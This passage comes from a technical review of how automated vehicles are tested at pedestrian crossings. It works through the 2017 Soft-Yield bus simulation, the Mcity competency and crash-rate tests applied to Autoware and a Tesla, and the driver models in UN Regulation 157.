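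The investigators chose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with complexity, so lower is better. The score kept falling as they added curves, but it changed by less than 10% beyond ten, so they stopped there to limit computing time and complexity. Ten curves in four dimensions have 149 adjustable numbers, or one for every 20 passes. That is probably enough data for common situations, but in unusual ones a few passes may determine the shape of a curve. The investigators compared the model with the raw data by plotting two variables at a time, but they report no test on passes kept out of the fitting.

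The mixture gives the probability of any combination of the four variables. To simulate a pedestrian, the investigators needed the probability of each walking speed when the other three variables are known. Statisticians call deriving this from the mixture conditioning. The simplified example below uses two variables, two curves and invented numbers.

| | Slow-bus curve | Fast-bus curve |
|---|---|---|
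| Weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean bus speed | 3 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Standard deviation of bus speed | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Mean walking speed | 1.2 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| Standard deviation of walking speed | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Covariance of the two speeds | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Before anyone knows how fast the bus is going, the average walking speed is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.7 = 1.40 m/s. Now suppose the bus is approaching at 5 m/s. Within each curve, the expected walking speed becomes

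mean walking speed + (covariance / variance of bus speed) × (bus speed − mean bus speed)

This gives 1.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.30 m/s for the slow-bus curve and 1.7 + 0.10 × (−1) = 1.60 m/s for the fast-bus curve. Knowing the bus's speed also removes some uncertainty about walking speed. The variance of walking speed falls by the covariance squared divided by the variance of bus speed, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.2 m/s to 0.19 m/s for the slow-bus curve and 0.17 m/s for the fast-bus curve.

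The weights change as well. A speed of 5 m/s is two standard deviations above the slow-bus mean but only one below the fast-bus mean, so this is more likely a fast-bus encounter. The heights of the two bell curves at 5 m/s are 0.054 and 0.242. Multiplying them by the old weights gives 0.032 and 0.097, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives new weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The average walking speed is now 0.25 × 1.30 + 0.75 × 1.60, or about 1.53 m/s. A simulator would pick the fast-bus curve three times out of four, then draw a walking speed from the chosen curve.

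Chen and colleagues did this with ten curves and three known variables, using matrices in place of the single covariance. They also swapped the roles of the two road users to get the probability of each vehicle speed, which they used for the simulated human driver.

One of the three known variables, the time advantage, is a problem because it depends on how fast the pedestrian is going to walk, which the simulator is meant to predict. The investigators say their simulated pedestrians respond to the vehicle's distance and speed, but they do not explain what value of the time advantage they supplied.

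### Fifty paired runs

Chen and colleagues ran the simulation in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. In each run, a vehicle approached a 9 m crossing at 5 m/s (18 km/h), and one pedestrian could arrive from either side once the vehicle was within 30 m. The pedestrian's walking speed was drawn from the mixture model on arrival and stayed constant throughout the crossing. They ran each encounter twice with the same pedestrian, once with the automated strategy and once with the modelled human driver.

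Once a second, the modelled driver calculated a desired speed from the pedestrian's position and speed, then accelerated or braked to reach it within the next second. After the pedestrian left, the driver accelerated back to 5 m/s at 1 m/s². The equations as printed limit acceleration but not braking, so the modelled driver could go from 5 m/s to a standstill in one second. A real bus driver with standing passengers would try hard to avoid braking that sharply.

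Over 50 pairs of runs, the automated strategy's passing time averaged 0.7044 of the human driver's, with a standard deviation of 4.54% of the mean. No crash occurred. Pairing the runs was a good design because a slow pedestrian then delays both drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the average ratio runs from about 0.695 to 0.713, so chance does not explain the difference between the two simulated drivers.

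### The braking rule under test

The automated strategy was the Soft-Yield model, which describes human drivers. Schroeder, Rouphail and colleagues had developed it in *Empirically-Based Performance Assessment & Simulation of Pedestrian Behavior at Unsignalized Crossings* (2014) to make simulated human drivers behave more realistically. They distinguished a hard yield, in which the driver stops completely, from a soft yield, in which the driver slows down but keeps rolling. To model the soft yield, they had 15 people recruited in Gainesville, Florida, drive an instrumented vehicle along two routes on the University of Florida campus.

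A driver in this model brakes steadily for a time T₁ and then coasts to the crosswalk at constant speed. The acceleration depends on the vehicle's speed and distance when the driver notices the pedestrian:

a = 0.0169 − 0.13986v + 0.010115R

At 5 m/s and 30 m, the equation gives 0.0169 − 0.6993 + 0.3035 = −0.379 m/s², which is very light braking. It explains only 34% of the variation in how hard the Gainesville drivers braked, so individual drivers often braked quite differently from what it predicts.

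The braking time follows from when the vehicle should arrive. Chen and colleagues set the arrival for the moment when the pedestrian finishes crossing, t_L = L₀ / vₚ, where L₀ is the 9 m length of the crossing. At 1.4 m/s she needs 9 / 1.4 = 6.43 s. The distance covered while braking plus the distance covered while coasting must add up to R:

vT₁ + ½aT₁² + (v + aT₁)(t_L − T₁) = R

Solving for T₁ gives the formula in their paper:

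T₁ = t_L − √(t_L² − 2(R − vt_L) / a)

At a constant 5 m/s, the vehicle would cover 32.14 m in 6.43 s, which is 2.14 m too far. The square root is √(41.33 − 11.31) = 5.48 s, so T₁ = 6.43 − 5.48 = 0.95 s. In that time the vehicle slows from 5.00 to 4.64 m/s. It covers 4.58 m while braking and 25.42 m while coasting. It reaches the crossing after 6.43 s, just as the pedestrian steps onto the far kerb.

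The margin depends on which side she starts from. Chen and colleagues do not give the lane layout, so the times here are based on the assumption that the 9 m consists of two 4.5 m lanes and that a car 1.8 m wide drives in the middle of one of them. If she starts from the kerb on the car's side, she is out of its path after 2.3 s, and the car arrives more than 4 s later. If she starts from the opposite kerb, she crosses the car's lane last and is out of its path after 5.46 s, which leaves a PET of just under 1 s. With a bus 2.5 m wide, the PET would be 0.7 s. If she paused in the road for a second, nothing in the published equations would make the vehicle brake again.

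Schroeder and colleagues had added a buffer to the pedestrian's crossing time, equal to the time it takes her to walk 3.5 feet. At 1.4 m/s this is 0.76 s, although their conclusions give the buffer as 0.25 s. The 2017 equations omit this buffer. Restoring the 0.76 s would lengthen the braking from 0.95 s to 2.7 s and lower the coasting speed from 4.6 to 4.0 m/s.

In their simulation, the soft yield was also only one of several responses. Every 0.1 s, the program checked whether a vehicle would reach the crosswalk while a pedestrian was still in its lane, and if so, forced the vehicle to yield. A separate model determined whether a yield was soft or hard. Chen and colleagues do not describe a hard yield or such a check for their automated vehicle, and without them the equations fail in some ordinary situations.

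For example, they fail for slow walkers. If a pedestrian takes longer than 9.2 s to cross, which means walking slower than 0.98 m/s, the number under the square root is negative. The vehicle then arrives before the pedestrian has finished crossing, even if it brakes at 0.379 m/s² all the way. With the lanes assumed above, a pedestrian who starts from the opposite kerb and walks at 0.8 m/s would still be in front of the vehicle when it arrived.

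Late arrivals cause the same problem. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s arrives when the vehicle is less than about 23 m away, the soft yield cannot delay the vehicle until she has crossed. The vehicle travels from 30 m to 23 m in 1.4 s, so the soft yield gives her enough time only if she arrives almost as soon as the vehicle comes within range.

The car's speed also matters. In the zebra-crossing example, the car was 30 m away and travelling at 10 m/s. The Soft-Yield equation gives a deceleration of 1.08 m/s², but the car needs 1.67 m/s² to stop within 30 m. It would therefore hit the pedestrian coming from the opposite kerb after 3.8 s, at nearly 6 m/s. Schroeder and colleagues used the hard yield for such cases.

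The 2017 paper does not explain what the simulated vehicle did when the formula had no solution. The small spread in the results suggests that this rarely or never happened, and that the 50 pedestrians arrived early and walked at similar speeds. If they did, the formula guaranteed that they would be off the road when the vehicle came, so the absence of crashes is hardly a finding about the strategy.

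### Whose 70%?

The headline comparison is between two sets of human drivers. The "human" side describes bus drivers beside a transit centre in Michigan, and the "automated" side describes 15 motorists on a campus in Florida. The result therefore gives no evidence that automation makes a vehicle quicker at a crossing. This does not make the Soft-Yield model a bad strategy for an AV, since engineers can reasonably program a vehicle to drive as people do.

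The comparison is uneven even between human drivers, because the Soft-Yield model leaves out every driver who stopped, while the Ann Arbor data include whatever the bus drivers did, presumably including full stops. In the roadside part of their study, Schroeder and colleagues found that about 44% of yielding drivers made a hard yield. The Ann Arbor data also come from a place with many pedestrians, where a driver may have slowed for a whole group, but the simulation applies the resulting speeds to one person crossing alone.

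The two simulated drivers also had different information. The automated strategy uses the pedestrian's walking speed to calculate, in a single step, when she will reach the far kerb. In the simulation this calculation is always right, because she never changes speed. The modelled human revises a desired speed every second without this prediction. Real pedestrians hesitate, speed up and turn back, as in the Xihua University recordings, where one gave up on crossing after noticing the car. Each change would spoil the automated vehicle's timing, while the modelled human could adjust within a second.

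Chen and colleagues could have made their human baseline more convincing by checking it against the recordings, but they report no such check. They had the real buses' positions and speeds, so they could have compared how long real and simulated drivers took to cover the last 30 m. The modelled driver is slower close to the crossing because the recorded buses were. Chen and colleagues consider this sensible for traffic safety, and it is, but a bus that slows down for a bus stop leaves the same pattern in the data. The modelled driver would then slow down there whether or not the pedestrian needed it.

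### Faster is not the same as better

The published results give only ratios, but the worked example allows a rough conversion to times. If the automated vehicle took 6.4 s to reach the crossing and this was 70% of the human time, the modelled human took about 9.1 s, at an average of 3.3 m/s (12 km/h). A vehicle that ignored the pedestrian and held 5 m/s would have taken 6.0 s and scored a ratio of 0.66, which looks better than 0.70.

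The car would not have hit her, either. After 6.0 s, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s has covered 8.4 m of the 9 m and, with the lanes assumed earlier, has cleared the car's path. A slower pedestrian, walking from the opposite kerb at 1.1 m/s, would have been in front of the car. So for many of the pedestrians the simulation could produce, neither passing time nor crashes would have distinguished a vehicle that yields from one that does not. A higher approach speed or a closer pedestrian would have made the test harder.

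Passing time also doesn't measure how the approach looks to the pedestrian. The automated vehicle in the example loses only 7% of its speed, which the pedestrian might not notice. The yielding drivers in Aachen slowed to an average of 1.29 m/s. Most Gainesville participants said they would slow to 5 to 10 mph for a pedestrian if they didn't have to stop, and the vehicle's coasting speed is 10.4 mph. A pedestrian who can't tell whether an approaching vehicle will yield may wait, and then the vehicle has saved time by failing to yield. The simulation could not reproduce this, because its pedestrians set off as soon as they arrived.

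### No crashes in fifty runs

Suppose the 50 simulated pedestrians were a fair sample of real ones. If the true chance of a crash per encounter is p, the chance of no crashes in 50 encounters is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 5.8%, so the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 6%. At a rate of 6%, a vehicle making as many passes as the buses did would hit more than 170 people. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 encounters, the investigators would have needed about 300,000 runs without a crash.

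*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes this problem for AV testing in general. When failures are rare, ordinary random testing needs an enormous sample. With a smaller one, testers can seriously underestimate the failure rate without any sign of the error.

A mixture model can help here because it gives the probability of each kind of encounter. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017) combined Gaussian mixtures with importance sampling, a technique in which the simulator produces dangerous encounters far more often than they occur and then corrects for the excess. If a certain kind of pedestrian appears once in 10,000 encounters and the simulator produces one in every 10, each crash with such a pedestrian counts as a thousandth of a crash. Zhao and Peng, two of the three investigators in the bus study, later returned to pedestrian crossings and used this technique in a paper with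 Wang, which *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) cites.

Importance sampling saves computing time, but it does not improve the model. The correction relies on the mixture's estimate of how rare a dangerous pedestrian is, and 2,973 passes contain little information about pedestrians who appear once in 10,000. Importance sampling also can't produce behaviour that the simulator lacks. For example, if the simulator gives each pedestrian a constant walking speed, no amount of sampling will produce one who stops halfway.

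### A demonstration of method

Chen and colleagues present their simulation as a demonstration and the Soft-Yield model as an example of a strategy to be tested. They call the strategy safe "under ideal conditions" and specify that the human driver it outpaced was modelled on data from Ann Arbor. They also write that a pedestrian model with more behaviours and features still needs to be developed. These caveats are fair, but they mostly concern the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues do not discuss using bus drivers as the human baseline, or the fact that their automated strategy also came from human drivers.

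The study succeeds as a demonstration. It starts with sensor recordings and ends with a number that compares two drivers, and almost every step is an equation that someone else can check or replace. A developer could substitute a real AV's software for the Soft-Yield rule and keep the rest of the procedure, and another city could use its own recordings.

The investigators draw limits on passing time and crash rate on a diagram but give neither limit a value. The comparison therefore can't yet be used to judge whether a vehicle passes or fails, even for their own example, which scored 0.7044 on passing time and zero on crash rate.

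## Simulation and track tests graded by human driving data

An assessment that Liu and colleagues developed at the same university sets numerical limits, unlike the bus study. Its competency test puts an AV through 14 set situations, and its simulated traffic test estimates how often the AV would crash. Both use recorded human driving, but many of the grades come from other sources.

The assessment takes its name and its track from Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site in Ann Arbor. Mcity proposed a forerunner in *Mcity ABC Test* (2019), after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In November 2023, researchers began testing a May Mobility shuttle with an early version of the two-part test (University of Michigan, *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity*, 2023). Liu and colleagues published a preprint with results for other vehicles in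 2025 and expanded it into two papers in October 2026. The results below are from the 2026 papers unless stated otherwise.

The 14 situations include cut-ins, turns across traffic, roundabouts, a traffic light, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a pedestrian who steps out elsewhere. In the crosswalk situation, the tester sets the pedestrian's walking speed and how far away the AV is when the pedestrian starts to cross. The pedestrian then crosses without reacting to the AV. This makes a case easy to repeat on a track, but it removes the negotiation over who goes first, so the AV only has to avoid a collision.

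There are 50 crosswalk cases, and the AV faces each of them three times. A single collision in the 150 runs fails the competency.

### Grading difficulty by human braking

The difficulty of a case depends on how hard the AV must brake. A vehicle travelling at speed v that has d metres in which to stop needs a steady deceleration of

a = v² / (2d)

Liu and colleagues compare the required braking with how hard drivers braked in the Argoverse 2 sensor logs. About 80% of the recorded decelerations were harder than 0.33 m/s², 10% were harder than 1.96 m/s², and 1% were harder than 3.78 m/s². These three values separate trivial, low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk cases. Cases that need more than 7.06 m/s² count as infeasible because that is the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.72 (0.72 × 9.81 m/s²). The tests use only the low-, medium- and high-risk cases.

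In the crosswalk test, the AV approached at 5 m/s (18 km/h), the speed it selected on an empty road. The simple formula gives the following grades for three distances.

| Distance available for stopping | Braking needed from 5 m/s | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.5 m/s² | Low |
| 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | Medium |
| 2.5 m | 5.0 m/s² | High |

At 40 m the case would be trivial (0.31 m/s²), and at 1.5 m it would be infeasible (8.3 m/s²). The zebra-crossing example is low-risk if the car brakes at once (1.67 m/s²) and medium-risk if the driver takes a second to react (2.5 m/s²).

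The published grades are stricter than this formula. In one run that Liu and colleagues label high-risk, the AV started about 9.8 m from the pedestrian, where the formula gives only 1.3 m/s². Even when the AV began to brake, they calculate that it needed only about 2.0 m/s², which barely qualifies as medium risk. Their grading must therefore include something else, perhaps a delay before braking.

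A percentile of recorded braking measures how rarely drivers brake that hard, not how difficult they find it. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² once a year may do so without trouble. Liu and colleagues also use the same boundaries for pedestrians on and off a crosswalk, although drivers may well brake differently for someone they did not expect to cross.

The competency test also gives the AV no credit for slowing down early, which is one of the main ways human drivers stay safe near a crossing. The test measures what the AV does once the pedestrian is already in the road. The testers calculate the risk levels from the AV's own speed, so a slower AV faces pedestrians who step out closer to it.

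Because fifty cases cannot cover every distance and walking speed, Liu and colleagues assume that an AV that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. They assume this holds over a smaller range for harder cases, so they place those closer together. If an AV passes all fifty, they certify the competency at a 95% confidence level.

That percentage is reliable only if the assumption holds, and one of Liu and colleagues' results counts against the assumption. In the test with a vehicle turning right in front of the AV, they ran one case three times, starting with the vehicles 1.25 to 1.28 s from a collision. In the 1.25 s run, the AV did not brake, and it crashed. In the other two, it braked and avoided a collision. If a few hundredths of a second can separate a pass from a crash, an untested case between two passes could also be a failure.

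### From aggressive to ultra-conservative

An AV can pass the competency test and still drive badly, so Liu and colleagues also grade its behaviour in the runs without a collision as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. They treat both extremes as faults because late braking can make other road users hesitate even if nobody is hurt, and excessive caution can hold up traffic or lead to rear-end crashes.

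One measure is post-encroachment time (PET). A PET below 1 s is aggressive, 1 to 1.5 s is assertive, 1.5 to 2 s is normal, 2 to 5 s is conservative, and 5 s or more is ultra-conservative.

None of these four boundaries is a percentile of recorded human PETs. The values of 1 s and 2 s come from Várhelyi's 1998 study of a zebra crossing. According to Liu and colleagues, that study treats a PET below 1 s as a serious conflict and a PET above 2 s as normal interaction, yet they classify anything above 2 s as conservative. The 1.5 s boundary is a critical value from research on predicting crashes, and 5 s is the default in US government software for finding conflicts in simulated traffic. Researchers developed these thresholds to identify dangerous encounters, which makes them a poor guide to when caution becomes excessive.

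The other boundaries have equally mixed origins.

| What the boundaries grade | Values | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of a case | 0.33, 1.96 and 3.78 m/s² | Recorded human braking |
| Limit of a feasible case | 7.06 m/s² | Tyre grip on a dry road |
| PET | 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 s | Earlier research and software defaults |
| Sideways distance to the pedestrian | 0.9, 1.5, 2 and 3 m | US and German overtaking laws, and observed overtaking of pedestrians |
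| Distance kept in front of the crossing | 0.5, 3, 8 and 15 m | Engineering judgement, except 15 m, which agrees with US guidance on road markings |
| Timing of braking | Instant response and a 1.5 s delay | Research on human reaction times, with engineering judgement for the outer categories |

The sideways distances don't suit a crosswalk well, because they describe how much room a driver should leave when overtaking someone. At a crossing, the pedestrian is walking out of the car's path, so the distance keeps growing.

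Human recordings therefore determine how difficult the cases are but have much less influence on how Liu and colleagues grade the AV's response. No human driver, real or modelled, went through the same 50 cases. The 2017 bus simulation was a more direct comparison because its automated and human drivers met the same pedestrians.

### What Autoware did at the crosswalk

Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe in simulation. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies, including the crosswalk, where it hit nobody in 150 runs.

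On the approach, the vehicle began to brake 0.6 to 1.5 s after the pedestrian set off, and its braking was normally timed in 148 runs. But it was slow to move off once the pedestrian had crossed. Its PET was conservative or ultra-conservative in 140 runs, normal in three, assertive in one and aggressive in six.

The 140 runs include 37 in which the AV had not entered the crossing when the test ended. A test ends as soon as a collision is no longer possible, so some of these AVs might have set off shortly afterwards. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count all 37 as ultra-conservative. Of the 113 runs with a measured PET, 62 had a PET between 5.0 and 6.6 s, and 41 had one between 2.0 and 4.9 s.

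A run's overall category is that of its most aggressive measure. Using post-encroachment time (PET) alone, 93% of runs are conservative or ultra-conservative. Adding sideways distance lowers that share to 71%.

The six aggressive runs have a PET of 0.6 to 0.9 s, but the published figures for the closest run are hard to reconcile. The AV stayed at least 4.48 m from the shared space while the pedestrian was in it, then entered 0.6 s after the pedestrian left. Covering 4.48 m in 0.6 s requires 7.5 m/s, but the AV was doing 5 m/s when it started to brake. The two measures presumably use different edges of the shared space. If Liu and colleagues measured PET from the edge they use for distance, this run's PET would be at least 0.9 s, and probably well over 1 s because the AV had slowed down, so the run might no longer count as aggressive.

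"Conservative" here means that the AV waited more than 2 s, whether or not most people would have waited as long. In the invented zebra-crossing example, the yielding drivers had an average PET of 2 s, so roughly half of them would be conservative on this scale. Waiting more than 5 s at an empty crossing is probably unusual, but a wait of 2.5 s may be ordinary. Liu and colleagues could base the scale on human behavior by collecting the PETs of drivers who yielded at similar crosswalks and setting the boundaries at percentiles, as they did for braking.

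Autoware's clean record at the crosswalk also applies only to narrow conditions. Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of all road users, so it did not have to detect the pedestrian. Away from a crosswalk, the same software braked late or not at all and hit the pedestrian in 79% of the 33 runs. In five of the seven runs without a collision, it passed before the pedestrian reached its path. Many unsignalized intersections have no painted crosswalk, and Autoware's success at a marked one is weak evidence of how it would behave at those.

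A pass may also depend on the version of the test. Liu and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported that Autoware passed six competencies, the same number as in 2026, but not the same six. Between 2025 and 2026, its result changed from pass to fail on the unprotected left turn and the roundabout merge, and from fail to pass on the cut-in and the drifting vehicle in the next lane. It passed the crosswalk test both times. The number of left-turn cases rose from 53 to 91, so changes to the test may explain part of the difference.

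### A Tesla and a dummy child

To show that the competency test also works with real cars, Liu and colleagues ran it at the Mcity track on a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5. In place of a pedestrian they used a child-sized dummy on a motorised platform low enough for a car to drive over. The platform used the car's satellite position to start moving at the right moment. The Tesla received no information from the testers and had to detect the dummy with its own sensors, which makes this a more complete test than Autoware's.

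The car drove at 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and passed all ten test cases. Five had a vehicle turning left in front of it and five had the dummy crossing away from a crosswalk, with at least one case at each risk level.

Five successes with a pedestrian are encouraging but weak evidence. If the cases had been a random sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Liu and colleagues fairly describe the track test as a demonstration. It did not include a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and it used old software, since Liu and colleagues had already reported the result in 2025.

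### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

In the second part of the assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test, the AV drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity among simulated human drivers, with no fixed cases. The testers estimate the AV's crash rate per mile.

The simulated drivers follow standard formulas for keeping a distance and changing lanes. Liu and colleagues took the distance-keeping settings from earlier studies that had fitted them to recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, and kept the simulator's default settings for lane changes. Drivers who follow these formulas never crash, because the formulas describe traffic in which nothing goes wrong.

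Liu and colleagues therefore added human error. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Drivers can also overlook a traffic light or sign. After each trial run, Liu and colleagues compare the simulated crashes with Michigan's records and adjust the probability of each kind of error. For example, if one error produces two crashes per million miles and the recorded rate is three, they raise its probability by half and run the simulation again. They limit each adjustment to between half and double the previous value, because crashes rise in proportion to errors only over a small range.

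Liu and colleagues adjusted the simulation's error probabilities to Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021. The final simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan data. They say this confirms the fidelity of the simulated traffic, but it shows mainly that the adjustment worked. A better test would be to predict crashes in a city or period whose records they had not used.

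### Making rare crashes common

At 3 crashes per million miles, a simulated driver averages about 333,000 miles between crashes. An AV would have to drive about a million miles in ordinary simulation without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often.

Liu and colleagues shorten this with importance sampling. At each moment, the program identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each manoeuvre the vehicle could make, the program multiplies its probability by the chance that it would cause a collision. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvre up to 3,000 times more likely, without changing the other vehicles' behaviour. Liu and colleagues cap the raised probability at 0.1 for intersections and 0.01 elsewhere.

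The program corrects for this by giving each run x a weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the run's probability in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the more dangerous traffic. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose another driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of pulling out in front of the AV at an intersection. Multiplying by 3,000 raises this to 3 in 100. If the driver pulls out and the AV crashes, the crash counts as 0.00001 / 0.03, or one three-thousandth of a crash. If the driver does not pull out, the run has a weight of 0.99999 / 0.97, or about 1.03. At a roundabout, the cap would limit the raised probability to 1 in 100, so the crash would count as one thousandth of a crash.

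To estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous, Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as a stand-in for the AV. This works well if the AV has trouble in the same situations as people. An AV with unusual weaknesses could crash in situations that the program rates as harmless and therefore doesn't make more frequent. With enough laps, the weights would still give the right answer, but a limited number of laps might contain none of these crashes.

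In about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the human rate covers all of Michigan while the simulation covers only city streets. State crash statistics also rely on police reports, which miss many minor collisions, whereas the simulation counts impacts below 5 mph. Neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of 1,000. Ordinary simulation would also have shown a gap this large, since it would have produced a crash about every 330 miles. Importance sampling becomes essential for an AV that drives about as safely as people do.

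### What equal crash rates leave open

Autoware's crash rate provides almost no information about pedestrian safety. The route that Liu and colleagues describe has main roads, signalized intersections and roundabouts, and the crashes they report are all between vehicles. Of these, roundabouts most resemble an unsignalized crossing, because an entering driver has to find a gap or rely on someone else to make one.

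Some of Autoware's crashes happened in roundabouts. When it was already in one and another driver pushed in, it did not respond until the other vehicle was in its path. Autoware had the right of way, but Liu and colleagues argue that it should have been more careful with a driver who showed no intention of stopping. A careful human driver would probably have braked.

The crash rate does not show how often the AV got stuck, because Liu and colleagues excluded those laps. An AV that freezes whenever another driver hesitates could therefore still have a very low crash rate. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after trying to steer around a vehicle that had edged in. Its developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

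The simulated drivers could also match Michigan's crash rate without yielding as Michigan drivers do. Suppose the recorded rate is 3 crashes per million miles, and drivers in two simulated towns let others in at roundabouts 20% and 80% of the time. If the first trial runs give 6 crashes per million miles in the first town and 2 in the second, halving drivers' errors in the first and raising them by half in the second would make both towns match the recorded rate. An AV would still face very different traffic in each.

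Another limitation is that the simulated drivers err only by failing to notice something. Liu and colleagues cite a US crash survey that attributes 41% of crashes to recognition failures and 33% to poor decisions. A driver who sees another car and wrongly expects it to give way is making a poor decision. This is an obvious way for an encounter at an unsignalized crossing to go wrong, but the simulation can represent it only as inattention.

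Liu and colleagues already have some of the data needed for a better check. They used rounD, a collection of German drone recordings, for the difficulty levels at roundabouts. The recordings also show who entered first and how large a gap each driver accepted, so the team could use them to test whether the simulated drivers give way as often as real ones, at least in Germany.

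## Reference driver models in regulation and how they match real drivers

The simulated traffic test at Mcity compares an AV's crash rate with that of all Michigan drivers, including those who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. UN vehicle rules set a higher standard, the competent and careful driver, which describes how a person ought to drive. To apply it, an approval authority needs to know what such a driver would have done in a given situation. For motorways, regulators use reference driver models, sets of equations for calculating what a specified driver would do.

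An average driver would be a weak standard. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that an AV could match a less competent driver and still be unsatisfactory. Average crash rates are also hard to test against. The paper cites a calculation that a developer would need 6.62 billion km of driving to show that an AV is about twice as safe as German drivers, judged by fatal crashes. Leaving careless drivers out of the statistics would lower the baseline crash rate and lengthen the test further. With a reference model, a tester can put the AV and the modelled driver through the same simulated event and see whether each crashes.

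An AV could also crash less often than a skilled driver over all events of one type and still crash in some that the driver would have handled, as De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) point out in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They leave open whether authorities and the public would accept that.

Wang and colleagues interpret "careful" as noticing a risk in time and "competent" as handling the vehicle well once the risk appears. They add that a reference driver can be too careful, because an AV held to that standard would make slow progress.

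### The two models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway lane. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide what a human could have prevented, an annex to the regulation describes two driver models. They cover three motorway events, as Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in front. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In the third, the car ahead brakes. The models do not include pedestrians or crossings, and the modelled drivers can brake but not steer.

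*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how both models handle a cut-in. The first uses fixed thresholds. The modelled driver treats the other car's movement as ordinary wandering while that car stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its own lane. Once the car leaves that zone, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking, but brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 s. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s², which is more than the 7.06 m/s² that Liu and colleagues treat as the limit of tyres on a dry road.

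According to Wang and colleagues, the parameters come from emergency braking experiments with trained drivers, which may explain the hard braking. Regulation 157 gives no source or reason for the values, although Olleja and colleagues found some background in a document from the Japanese car industry.

The second model, the fuzzy safety model, predicts the other car's path and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first score measures how far the situation falls short of what a defensive driver would accept. The second rises above 0 only when a crash is imminent. While the second score is 0, the model brakes in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a first score of 0.25 produces 1 m/s². When a crash is imminent, it can brake at up to 6 m/s². "Fuzzy" refers to these graded scores, which replace the yes-or-no thresholds of the first model.

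### A cut-in worked through the threshold model

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a slower one in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s. The gap between them is 35 m when the slower car starts to move across at 1 m/s. The slower car leaves the wandering zone after 0.375 s, and the modelled driver is ready to brake 1.15 s later, at 1.525 s. The gap has then shrunk to 19.75 m. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is just under 2 s, so the modelled driver brakes at once.

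While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 m and the closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s. At full braking, the gap shrinks by a further 3.9 m before the driver matches the other car's speed. The cars end up about 10 m apart, so a collision here would count as preventable under the model.

With a longer gap, the model looks less like a careful driver. If the cut-in starts 60 m ahead, the driver is ready to brake at 1.525 s, when the gap is about 45 m and the TTC is 4.5 s. But the TTC is too long to trigger braking, so the driver holds 30 m/s for another 2.5 s and then brakes at 7.6 m/s². Braking at only 1.5 m/s² as soon as the driver was ready would have left almost the same final gap, about 11 m.

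The model also handles abrupt cut-ins poorly, because its reaction time is the same for a swerve as for a slow drift. If the other car swerves across at 2 m/s from a gap of 20 m, the modeled driver begins to brake after 1.34 s, with 6.6 m left, and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6.6 m/s. A driver who braked equally hard half a second earlier would have had 2 m to spare.

The thresholds would make even less sense at a crossing. In the zebra-crossing example, the car is 30 m away at 10 m/s when the pedestrian steps off. If her first step started the modelled driver's reaction time, the driver would start braking 18.5 m from her and stop 9 m short, at more than eight times the average deceleration of drivers who yielded to pedestrians in Aachen. If she waited at the kerb, nothing would trigger the model, so it could not show whether a careful driver would have let her cross.

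### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested the two models on real emergencies from SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their cars over two years. They used 38 cut-ins that ended in near-crashes, in which the driver avoided a crash only by a sudden manoeuvre. They reconstructed both vehicles' positions from the front camera and radar.

They then replaced the human driver's response with that of a model. The simulated car kept a constant speed from the moment the real driver had begun to slow until the model braked. The other car followed its recorded path throughout. They also ran each event with no response, and 24 of the 38 ended in a crash. The other 14 events therefore show when a model brakes but not whether it can prevent a crash.

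| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

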